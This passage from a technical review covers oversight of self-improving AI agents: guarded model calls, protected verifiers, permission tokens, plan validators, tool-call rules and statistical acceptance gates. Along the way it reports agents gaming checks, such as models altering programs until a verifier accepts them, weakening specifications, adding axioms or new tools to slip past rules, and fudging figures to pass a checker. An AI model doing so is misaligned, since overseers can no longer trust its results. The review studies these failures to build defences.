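$$\text{for all } \theta \text{ and all } x: \quad \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi(x, G_\theta(x)).$$

This argument holds whatever the model does. Training the model further, replacing it or rewriting its instructions may change how often the call returns "unreadable", but cannot make the call return an entry that does not add up. The proof for a guarded call therefore still holds after edits to prompts and weights, which are the edits that regression verification handles worst. A change to the checker or the fallback requires a new proof.

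A program must be able to evaluate the rule on a single input and output. It can check a sum this way, but it can't check whether the tool would give the same answer for every possible scan of the invoice, because it would have to try them all.

### From guarded calls to a whole agent

SEVerA builds an agent in four stages, in which a planner model does the writing:

1. In ideation, the planner proposes guarded calls suited to the task, each with its own contract, prompting program and fallback. The verifier checks that each fallback meets its contract.
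2. In search, the planner writes a complete agent program in a restricted form of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may use a model only through a guarded call.
3. In verification, Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the user's specification. If it fails, the planner receives the paths through the program that Dafny could not prove, and tries again.
4. In learning, training adjusts the models' weights to earn more reward and to pass the checkers more often. SEVerA skips this stage for models whose weights the vendor keeps private.

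SEVerA adds each verified agent to a pool. The planner uses the examples on which the best agent scores badly to guide its next attempt, and after a fixed budget SEVerA returns the agent with the highest reward. The method is mostly synthesis-driven, though later rounds build on earlier agents' failures.

The third stage is necessary because correct parts can combine into a faulty program. Suppose the agent converts each amount to another currency after the guarded call and rounds it to the nearest cent. Two items of $0.50 at a rate of 0.85 become 0.43 each and sum to 0.86, but the total of $1.00 becomes 0.85. The verifier would reject this program, and the planner could repair it by computing the total from the rounded items.

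An example from Banerjee and colleagues shows how much freedom the proof leaves for learning. The program must recover a formula from noisy measurements of $\sqrt{1.23x}$, where $x$ is never negative. The specification requires the result to be at least $x^{0.8}$ when $x$ is at most 1, and at least $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is larger. The verifier rejects the candidate $ax+b$ with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, because setting both to 0 would break the rule. It accepts $ax^d$ with $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8, because every such pair obeys the rule. Training could then use any pair in these ranges, and it settled on $a=1.11$ and $d=0.503$, which is almost exactly the true formula.

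### Results on five benchmarks

Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with existing methods and, on most tasks, with a version of itself that did not enforce the specification. In HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent receives a Dafny program and must add the hints that the verifier needs to prove it correct, without otherwise altering the program. Many of these hints are loop invariants, statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. The two τ²-bench sets simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, where every tool call must follow company policy. In GSM-Symbolic, the agent turns school maths problems into formulas, which must be grammatically valid.

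| Benchmark | Best existing method | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% |
| DafnyBench (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% |
| τ²-bench retail (Qwen3-8B) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% |
| τ²-bench airline (Qwen3-8B) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% |
| GSM-Symbolic (Qwen3-8B) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not given | 66.0% |

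The brackets show how often each method broke the rules. SEVerA never did, as the proof implies, so the tests mainly confirm that the implementation works. The other methods' violations show what the rules prevent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without SEVerA broke the rule on 8.1% of the HumanEvalDafny programs, sometimes by changing a program until the verifier accepted it.

In a further test on 35 formula-recovery problems, SEVerA found a verified program for 33 and returned nothing for the other two. PySR, a standard formula-search program, broke the specification on 63% of the 35 problems.

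### Whether constraints also improve performance

Banerjee and colleagues argue that constraints improve performance as well as safety, because they rule out shortcuts and push the search towards better programs. The table seems to support this, since SEVerA beats its unconstrained version on all four benchmarks where they compared the two.

The airline result is weak evidence because the test set had only 38 tasks, so the scores of 52.6% and 44.7% represent 20 and 17 solved tasks. The largest gain, on GSM-Symbolic, comes mostly from training. SEVerA scored 53.2% before fine-tuning and 66.0% afterwards, while the method it beat was not fine-tuned. Without fine-tuning, SEVerA answered 25 of 47 questions correctly, compared with 21 for the other method.

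The best evidence comes from DafnyBench, where SEVerA gains about 10 points on some 700 programs. Part of this gain is automatic, because the score counts an altered program as a failure and SEVerA never alters one. But even if altered programs count as successes, the unconstrained version reaches 84.8%, 4.3 points behind SEVerA. A capable model may not need this help. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a separate DafnyBench run in which the strongest single model reached about 89% without SEVerA.

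Better information probably explains more of the gain than the removal of shortcuts. When a guarded call rejects an output, the model receives a message identifying which part of the rule failed. On HumanEvalDafny, SEVerA's score fell from 97.0% to 88.8% when retries omitted this message, which removed about two-thirds of its lead over the unconstrained version. In the customer-service tests, the unconstrained version's planner also never received the policy rules, so the two versions differed in the information they had as well as in what they could do.

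Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, guarding a model never lowers its reward. One is that any output that obeys the rule earns more than any output that breaks it. A company might well prefer an invoice reading that is one cent off to the word "unreadable", in which case this condition fails and the guard can lower the reward.

### A fixed judge for an agent that rewrites itself

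SEVerA proves properties of the agent's program before the agent runs. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent rewrite itself freely and checks every answer it gives. The agent proves mathematical theorems in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step of a proof.

The agent can rewrite its workflow, prompts, tools and the code that proposes further rewrites. It cannot change the fixed runtime, which contains the protected verifier, the scoring and the rules for choosing tasks. The runtime ignores the agent's report of success. It combines the theorem it set with the proof the agent returned, and checks the result with its own copy of Lean. It rejects commands that could replace the theorem with an easier one, as well as "sorry" and "admit", which stand in for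 missing proofs. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the workspace.

The starting agent made one attempt at each proof, and the search ran for 15 generations. On 244 held-out problems from the miniF2F benchmark, the solve rate rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. During the search, the system replaced tasks that every agent had mastered and moved to harder ones as the best agent improved. A second search with a fixed set of tasks reached only 32.0%.

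That comparison favours the changing tasks, because Li and colleagues reported the best agent from each search after testing nine from the first on the held-out problems and only two from the second. They also ran each search only once, and the scores varied widely, with one agent from generation 9 solving just 11.9%. A hand-designed agent with a different model has solved 99.2% of the same problems. Checking the answers thus ensured that the scores were genuine, but didn't make each new agent better than the last.

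The highest-scoring agents mostly refined one simple loop, in which the agent writes a full proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. They also gained tools for checking that a theorem exists before citing it. More ambitious new workflows split a theorem into smaller lemmas, but often could not combine the proved lemmas into a proof of the original theorem.

Later agents also came to rely on "native_decide", a Lean command that proves a claim by running compiled code, so the proof depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Some verification projects forbid this command. Its use does not mean that any of these proofs are wrong, but it shows that a search will use any proof method its acceptance check allows.

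### New tools without new permissions

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies proof to the harness. The L3M harness is written in Lean and lets agents create new tools but not give themselves new permissions.

A person first grants the agent certain kinds of access, such as to one folder or a list of websites. When the agent starts, the harness issues a token for each permission, and every file or network operation requires the matching token. The agent writes a new tool as a Lean program whose type lists the kinds of access it uses. The harness loads the tool only if it passes a set of safety checks, and offers it to the agent only if the agent holds the matching tokens.

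| What Eisenach and colleagues prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path that leads out of the agent's folders | Links inside the folders that point elsewhere, which the harness checks at run time |
| A sub-agent starts with no more permissions than its parent | Permissions that a person grants later |
| An admitted tool directly names only approved operations | Whether all the checks together would contain a malicious program |
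| The harness can restore a file that an agent edited | Whether Git, which stores the old copy, returns the same bytes |

These theorems cover individual checks in the running code, and Eisenach and colleagues state that they have not proved a whole session safe. The theorems also do not address whether a tool does its job. Suppose the invoice agent had no network permission and wrote a tool to read a new supplier's invoices. L3M is designed to stop that tool from sending the invoices to a stranger, but the tool could still misread every one of them.

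L3M's experiments also show that restricting an agent's tools can lower its performance. On 37 command-line tasks with three attempts each, Claude Opus 5 scored 41.7% when L3M gave it a general command shell and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or had limited in advance. Letting the agent write its own tools accounted for less than 3 points of that 27.0%, or about one task. Claude Code, a commercial harness, scored 59.5% with its permission checks off, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute part of its lead over L3M to L3M's lack of tuning.

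This is consistent with the SEVerA results because the two systems restrict different things. SEVerA's rules describe an acceptable output and help the model correct a bad one, while L3M's strictest setting removes a tool that many tasks need.

### Models that write proofs

Until recently, models could not reliably produce the proofs that such systems need. In May 2026, the best model reported on VeriContest, a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, could prove only 13.95% of given programs correct on its first try. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for the benchmark's 1,007 problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, which would be cheap enough for an agent to prove something about every tool it writes.

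The two results are not directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues used their own company's verifier and allowed up to 40 official checks per theorem. But 71% of the proofs passed the first check. With the benchmark's original verifier, the same model failed on only one of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

Larger programs remain harder to prove correct. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) gave eight agents 159 Rust programs with specifications and up to 100 tool calls for most of them. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the programs correct, but only 50.0% of the larger ones. The next-best model proved 18.9% overall. Many of these proofs treat numbers as exact, whereas real programs often round them. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3, so an invoice tool could break a rule that it provably obeys under exact arithmetic.

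Models can also write a program and its proof together. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote a program, its loop invariants and its proof from a given specification, and revised the program when part of the proof failed. Claude 4.5 Opus solved 74.1% of the tasks in one benchmark, Verina, and 62.1% in another. Coding agents have since helped with much larger projects. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how they helped move an already verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

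Most of this evidence comes from tasks where the model was given the specification. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but an acceptable specification for only 48%. These tasks are also much tidier than an agent's harness. According to *P³* (2026), earlier benchmarks mostly use hand-picked single functions or code that people had already annotated for a verifier.

### Proofs of too little

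A proof is only as useful as the specification it checks the program against. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) reproduced a published method for generating verified code and found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard benchmark. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved basic properties, such as that the code would finish, but not that it returned the right answer. The method's example prompts had no postconditions either, so the model may have copied their form.

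Requiring a specification helps, but the specification can still be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification says only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns 0 is then provably correct. Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every verified part to refer to a separately defined specification, yet 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% failed on a second. Translation errors or faulty tests could explain some of these failures. The researchers also examined 1,316 verified programs that had passed the second benchmark's tests, and only 41% met a stricter standard, which included checking that the postcondition rejects wrong answers.

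People also write flawed specifications. Gloeckle and colleagues' models proved that no program could meet 12 of Verina's specifications. Other specifications already contained code that computes the answer, so a model could copy it, leaving almost nothing to prove. GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks when it could reuse such code, and 51.9% when a second model rejected solutions that did.

An agent that writes its own specification can easily pass verification by making the specification weak. SEVerA limits this risk by taking the overall specification from the user. Its planner writes contracts only for individual model calls, and an empty contract would usually leave the verifier unable to prove the user's rule. L3M has a similar weakness when agents modify its source code. A change that breaks a theorem will not compile, but a change that also rewrites the theorem may compile, so Eisenach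 and colleagues recommend that someone other than the optimising agent hold the specification.

Even a sensible rule can accept wrong results and reject correct ones. The invoice rule accepts a wrong reading that happens to add up, and rejects a correct reading of an invoice whose total includes a discount not listed as an item. The company would see a growing number of "unreadable" results and have to rewrite the rule.

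### Trusted checkers and useless compliance

SEVerA's proof also assumes, without proving it, that the user's checkers work, that every library function meets its stated contract, and that the translation from Dafny to Python preserves the program's meaning. Earlier checkers for the Dafny task compared programs as text and missed some forbidden changes, which inflated agents' scores. SEVerA's checker compares the programs' structure instead.

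SEVerA's users must also supply axioms, statements about library functions that the verifier accepts without proof. One of Banerjee and colleagues' published axioms is

$$\text{if } x \le 1 \text{ and } d_1 \ge d_2, \text{ then } x^{d_1} \le x^{d_2}.$$

As printed, the axiom is false for some negative numbers. With $x=-1$, $d_1=2$ and $d_2=1$, it implies that 1 is at most −1. The error is harmless in the example, where the program takes powers only of positive numbers, but a different program could pass verification because of it. An agent that can add axioms could make almost anything provable, so the axioms should be protected along with the verifier.

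A fallback can also obey the rule without being useful. An invoice tool that always returned "unreadable" would never break the company's rule. In SEVerA, the fallback produced the final output in 5.1% of HumanEvalDafny cases but 21.6% of airline cases, where the fallback alone would have solved only about 5% of the tasks. A violation rate of zero is therefore hard to interpret without the fallback rate.

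If a model is trained to avoid the fallback and its reward depends on passing the checker, it can learn to change a line item until the sum comes out right. That would turn an obvious failure into a wrong entry that looks correct. On GSM-Symbolic, training only to pass the checkers raised the number of correct answers by one out of 47. Training only on correct answers raised it by four, and training on both raised it by six. Success therefore needs to be measured against something other than the rule, such as the bookkeepers' 900 confirmed readings.

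Many goals have no formal statement. SEVerA's airline agent obeyed every policy rule but still failed to resolve nearly half of the customers' requests, because the rules covered which actions were allowed, not whether customers got what they needed. For payment reminders, the company could prove that letters go only to customers whose accounts show a debt and that the amount in each letter matches the ledger, but not that a letter is polite or will persuade the customer to pay.

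## Checking generated and repaired plans

A plan is a list of actions for one known starting situation, so a checker can verify it by simulating it once from beginning to end. A program is harder to prove correct because it has to work on every valid input. The check on a plan is the same whether an agent wrote the plan from scratch or repaired an old one.

### Simulating a plan step by step

In classical planning, a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it adds and deletes. For a state $S$ and an action $a$,

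$$\text{Result}(S,a) = \begin{cases} (S \cup \text{add}(a)) \setminus \text{delete}(a) & \text{if every precondition of } a \text{ is in } S \\ \text{undefined} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A plan is valid if every step has a defined result and the last state contains every goal.

Blocksworld, a standard test problem, has a robot hand that holds one block at a time. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, C is on top of A, and the goal is to have A on B. An agent proposes four actions:

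| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lift C off A | C is on A, nothing is on C, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, and A is clear |
| 2 | Put C on B | The hand holds C, nothing is on B | C is on B, and the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up A | A is on the table, nothing is on A, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
| 4 | Put A on B | The hand holds A, nothing is on B | Fails, because C is on B |

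The first unmet precondition is in step 4, but the mistake is in step 2. An agent that changed only the failing step might put A back on the table. Every action would then be possible, but the plan would still be invalid because it would not reach the goal. Putting C on the table in step 2 repairs the plan and leaves the other three actions unchanged.

Researchers usually write such problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) and check plans with the program VAL. According to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), VAL checks the preconditions and the goal, and identifies the first action whose preconditions fail.

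### Why finding a plan is harder than checking one

Checking a plan takes time polynomial in its length, because the checker only looks up a few facts and updates the state at each step. Finding a plan can take far longer. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, note that Bylander's result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions.

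Finding a plan can be difficult because there are so many possible states. Thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion states, and a planner may have to search a large share of them. Some problems also have only very long solutions. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so checking a solution takes a while even if each move is quick to check.

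VAL accepts a plan only if it works in the given model of the world, so a plan cannot pass by luck, as a candidate scored on a noisy benchmark can. An agent can therefore try a million plans and keep the first one VAL accepts without raising the risk of a false acceptance.

### Adapting an old plan

Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* that adapting an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than making a new one, even if the new problem has the same starting state and only one additional goal.

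They suppose that a fast method could adapt any plan when the problem gains one goal. An agent could then start with an empty plan and no goals, add the goals one at a time, and adapt the plan after each addition. Ten goals would take ten fast adaptations, so planning from scratch would be fast too. Therefore, if planning is hard in general, adapting a plan to one more goal must also be hard in general.

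Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can make the task harder than starting again. Nebel and Koehler construct a type of problem that shows this. The old plan contains many pairs of steps, and each step removes a resource. The new goals require at least one resource from each pair, and the remaining resources must together satisfy a list of conditions. A planner that starts from scratch skips all these steps, keeps every resource and easily meets the conditions. A planner that has to keep as many old steps as possible can drop only one step from each pair. With 30 pairs, it has more than a billion combinations to choose from. Finding one that works is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

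Nebel and Koehler also timed two planners that reused old plans. One adapted plans for stacking up to nine blocks into plans for stacking eight. When every block started on the table in both problems, adaptation never took longer than planning from scratch. When some blocks started in stacks, it sometimes took more than five times as long. The other planner saved time by reusing plans for handling e-mail but lost time with blocks, because blocks are interchangeable and it had many ways to match the old ones to the new ones. The timings come from 1990s software, but an agent that searches a large library for an old plan to reuse still has to spend time on the search.

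Later experiments were more favourable to repair. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared planning from scratch with adapting the existing plan when the world or the goals change. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one, a property called stability, and could also find it faster. These results are consistent with the worst-case proofs, which also cover problems where the old plan is no help. Real disruptions often leave most of a plan usable, and the repair method could change as much of the plan as necessary.

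Repair is therefore most likely to save time when the new problem is close to the old one, the agent already has the right plan at hand, and planning from scratch is slow. Repair can be worthwhile even when it takes longer, if people have already approved the old plan or booked staff and equipment for it. A reviewer has much less to reconsider if one step in a forty-step plan changes than if the whole plan is new.

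An automatic checker saves less work. If the agent changes step 2, the checker can reuse the state after step 1 but must simulate every later step again, because those steps now start from different states. Regression verification of code can skip an unchanged function when its inputs are the same, but an unchanged action later in a plan may no longer be possible.

### Language models and external validators

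Language models used to be poor planners. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored about 30% on Blocksworld, compared with about 78% for people. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a design in which such a model suggests plans, external critics check them and return objections, and the model tries again. Any guarantee comes from the critics and doesn't depend on the model's ability to plan or to judge its own plans.

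Newer models plan much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight competition domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and VAL checked every plan. A second version of the tasks replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

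| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best classical planner but used far more compute, and it still failed to produce a valid plan for 115 tasks. The validator remains necessary because a language model that can't solve a task may return an invalid plan, whereas a classical planner returns none.

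A validator's error messages can also help the model revise its plan. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning*, returned the errors to the model for up to five rounds. GPT-4o's success rate on Blocksworld rose from 35.5% to 69.5%. On a version with arbitrary names, DeepSeek-R1's rose from 43.3% to 65.5%. The error messages account for only part of the gain, because the full method also describes the task in plain language and allows more attempts. In a separate breakdown for GPT-4o, which starts from a higher baseline of 53.3%, the plain-language description added 1.7 points and the feedback rounds added 14.5.

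Error messages differ in how much information they give the model. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from a text game. A model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The simplest message contained only the fact that command 1 was not allowed, which meant the second command because the count starts at zero. A fuller message named "open chest" as the problem and listed the 12 commands possible at that point. With either message, the revised plan also had to pass the validator.

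To find out whether feedback is better than starting again, researchers have to give both methods the same budget. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) compared them on visual planning puzzles, allowing about 40,000 tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) for each puzzle. Fresh attempts solved 40.6% of the puzzles, and repairs guided by pictures of the error solved 39.1%. The difference of 1.5 points could be due to chance (95% interval −1.9 to 4.8). When the model was told only that its plan had failed, repairs solved 36.1%.

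The pictures did help the model fix the error they showed, which it removed in 175 of 417 first revisions, compared with 70 for fresh attempts. But only 43 of those 175 revisions solved the puzzle, and the other 132 failed somewhere else. The blocks example has the same problem, because the obvious repair to step 4 makes the plan miss its goal.

This experiment is close to the equal-budget comparison missing from the studies of self-made tools and skills. Its result may not apply to tools, because a new tool may lack abilities that the old one had, whereas a fresh plan for a puzzle doesn't put any earlier work at risk.

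### Rules on the order of tool calls

An agent often chooses its next tool call only after getting the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check in advance. Instead, a checker can compare each proposed call with the calls already made. This requires temporal rules, which state what must happen before or after something else.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C. One of its rules for a shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already confirmed the customer's identity and the order belongs to that customer. When the model proposes a call, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record of calls would break a rule. If so, the system blocks the call and has the model generate another.

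Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time and GPT-5 83.7% on a mix of ordinary customer-service tasks and tasks designed to induce violations. With Agent-C, both reached 100%, as its design guarantees. The share of ordinary tasks they completed within the rules rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points, but both still completed fewer than half of the airline tasks. SEVerA's airline agent similarly followed every rule but left many requests unresolved. In a test on ordinary tasks with a smaller model, Agent-C also took 44% longer than an unguarded agent.

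An agent can obey a list of prohibitions by doing nothing. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, add duties to the prohibitions. In their example, a company's travel manual requires staff to check the distance before booking a trip. For a trip from $x$ to $y$, the rule is

$$\neg\,\text{book}(x,y) \;\;\mathbf{W}\;\; \text{check distance}(x,y),$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and $\mathbf{W}$ means that the left side must hold until the right side happens, or for ever if it never does. A second rule forbids flights of less than 500 km. An agent that checked the distance and then stopped would satisfy both rules, so a third requires a successful booking before the agent finishes.

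MENTOR treats the work as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule or could lead to a situation in which the agent can't avoid breaking one. MENTOR blocks unsafe calls and suggests a different call that would make progress. Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent succeeded on all five runs of a task. With MENTOR, this rate rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and by 3 to 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 across four areas of work, though the smallest gains could be due to chance. The highest of the eight resulting rates was 77%.

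The guarantee depends on how well the manual is translated into logic. In MENTOR, one model translates the manual, and another writes example runs and labels them as allowed or forbidden. The two models revise their work until the rules and labels agree or they reach a set limit. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement does not prove the rules capture every requirement. A further model, which can also make mistakes, converts free text, such as the user's request, into facts the checker can use.

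The record of past calls must also contain what the rules refer to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied general rules to recorded runs. The rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs, largely because the records rarely included approvals.

These checks suit agents that revise their prompts better than agents that build tools. Agent-C and MENTOR both assume a fixed set of tools, so their rules still apply when an agent changes its prompt. Suppose a rule lets the invoice agent call its payment tool only after a bookkeeper has approved the invoice, and the agent writes a second tool that sends payments directly to the bank. The rule does not mention the new tool, so it would not stop those payments. The company could prevent this by routing every payment through the original tool, or by refusing to load a new tool until someone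 has written rules for it.

### When the agent also writes the model of the world

A checker can show only that a plan is valid in the checker's own model. Suppose the model's description of "put C on B" omits that B is then no longer clear. The checker would accept the faulty four-step plan, and the robot would try to put A where C already is.

This matters more when a language model writes the description. In a common arrangement, the model translates a text into PDDL, and a classical planner finds a plan guaranteed to be valid under that description. If the description is wrong, the planner will still find plans, but they may not work. So it isn't enough to check that the file has no syntax errors and that the planner can solve problems with it.

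*SPAR* (2025) generates planning models for flying robots and tests them in two directions against a model known to be correct. The first test runs plans from the generated model in the correct one, and a failure means the generated model allows something impossible. The second runs plans from the correct model in the generated one, and a failure means the generated model forbids something possible. In the blocks example, the first test could expose the missing effect of putting C on B, while the second would expose an unnecessary precondition, such as a rule that the hand can pick up only the smallest block.

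Both tests require a correct model, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. Research largely avoids this problem by using domains that people have already described. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (November 2026) still evaluated its method on ten planning-competition domains. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) relies on human experts after the automatic checks, because a domain may have several correct descriptions and language models often use different names from the sample answer.

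An agent that revises an existing model can use its own history instead. Every plan that worked in the real world should still be valid in the revised model, so these plans serve the same purpose as the 900 confirmed invoices. But successful plans can only show that a model is too strict. To find out that it is too permissive, the agent needs records of actions that failed. An agent building a new model for an unfamiliar environment has neither kind of record.

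An agent that can edit its model could also make a rejected plan valid by deleting the precondition that failed. The model should therefore be part of the protected verifier, or at least have its own acceptance gate that rejects any revision contradicting the recorded successes and failures.

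## Statistical tests for deciding whether to keep a change

A change that can't be proved correct has to be tested on a sample of tasks. Most self-evolving agents score the current version and the changed one on a small test set, and keep the change if it scores higher. This simple rule can detect one large improvement, but it leads to many wrong decisions when an agent tries dozens of small changes.

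### Why a higher score is weak evidence

Suppose an edit changes the outcome of 8 out of 40 test tasks and is as likely to break each one as to fix it. The score rises if the edit fixes at least five of the eight, which has a probability of 36%. An agent that tried 20 such edits and kept those that raised the score would log about seven of them as improvements.

Shawn (2026) observed this in *PACE*, where agents used small Qwen2.5 models to solve school maths problems and a separate language model proposed edits to their prompts. The agents answered with some randomness, and no large improvement was available. A gate that kept every edit that raised the score on 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of those edits brought no improvement on 120 fresh problems. The smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points over the run.

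Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, trace such errors to three sources. First, an agent that picks the best of several candidates tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. Second, each further round adds another chance of a mistake. Third, if the agent uses earlier test results to design new candidates and then tests them on the same tasks, the candidates come to fit those tasks in particular. Standard corrections for repeated testing deal with the first two sources but assume that the agent did not use the test results to design the candidates.

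Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the combined effect in a study they had planned in writing beforehand. In each of 20 rounds, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the gate kept the best one if it outscored the current version. With 16 reused test items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 fresh items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They also tested GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, with 16 validation items. When GEPA started from a program it had already optimised, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

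A small test set can leave an agent worse than it began. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), on agents that act in the physical world, describes a loop that kept a revision only if it did better than the current version on the same cases. The loop raised success on held-out cases from 51% to 67% over 30 rounds. But with only five trial runs per round, the final harness succeeded 47% of the time.

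### Two ways to count false acceptances

A false acceptance is the keeping of a change that does not raise the agent's true average score. Changes that make no difference count as well as harmful ones. If a run accepts $R$ changes and $F$ of them are false, there are two common ways to measure the gate's reliability:

$$\text{chance of any false acceptance} = P(F \ge 1), \qquad \text{false share} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{F}{\max(R,1)}\right].$$

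The familywise error rate is the probability that a run accepts at least one false change, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of accepted changes that are false. If a run accepts 20 changes and one is false, the false share is only 5%, but the run counts as a failure under the stricter familywise measure. The two rates are equal when every candidate is worthless, because any acceptance then makes the false share 100%. A company would probably want the stricter measure for an agent that pays suppliers, but might settle for a low false share for one that drafts internal summaries.

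### Paired comparisons and bets

A test needs less data if both versions attempt the same tasks, because the difficulty of the tasks then affects both equally. Only tasks with different outcomes help to decide between the versions. A win is a task that only the candidate solves, and a loss is one that only the incumbent solves. If the candidate is no better, a win is no more likely than a loss.

*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to edits of an agent's skills. Five wins and three losses are not enough to pass, since a worthless edit does at least that well 36% of the time. Eight wins and no losses are enough, because the chance is only 0.4%. A gate based only on the average score accepted edits that broke up to 45.6% of the tasks an agent could already solve. SAGE, which also limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break, reduced that figure to zero on the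 same benchmark. It had the higher final score of the two in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, by 8.7 points on average. However, the published results have no error ranges. The test's guarantee also covers only a single comparison, while the agent reuses its test tasks across comparisons.

The SAGE test also requires fixing the number of tasks in advance. If the gate checked the result after every task and stopped as soon as it looked good, false acceptances would become more common. PACE avoids this problem with a betting test. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its balance on each informative task being a win. A win multiplies the balance by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the candidate once the balance reaches 20, which takes eight straight wins, or more tasks if there are any losses.

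If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the game is at best fair, so the gate's average final total can't exceed the one unit it started with. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were greater than 1 in 20, stopping at 20 would yield more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false acceptance is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks the total. In general, a threshold of $1/\alpha$ limits this chance to $\alpha$, which is known as Ville's inequality.

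To see whether PACE would still accept real improvements, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt. In each run, PACE kept only the edit that removed it, while 30% to 42% of the changes the simple gate accepted were false improvements. PACE also needed about 18% fewer test runs because it could stop early. When the planted fault was milder, PACE's caution limited its average gain to 14 of the roughly 18 points that removing the fault was worth.

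PACE limits the chance of false acceptance for each candidate separately, so a run with 100 worthless candidates could still produce up to five false acceptances on average.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, extend this control to the whole run. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine had to prove that a rewrite would help. The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) instead requires strong evidence that the candidate does better on a stated score, in five steps:

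1. The agent develops candidates and may screen them on development tasks.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the incumbent, the score and the rule for drawing test tasks.
3. The gate sets aside an error allowance $\alpha_k$ for this test, the $k$-th of the run, before any result is known.
4. Both versions attempt freshly drawn tasks, and the gate updates its evidence score as the results arrive.
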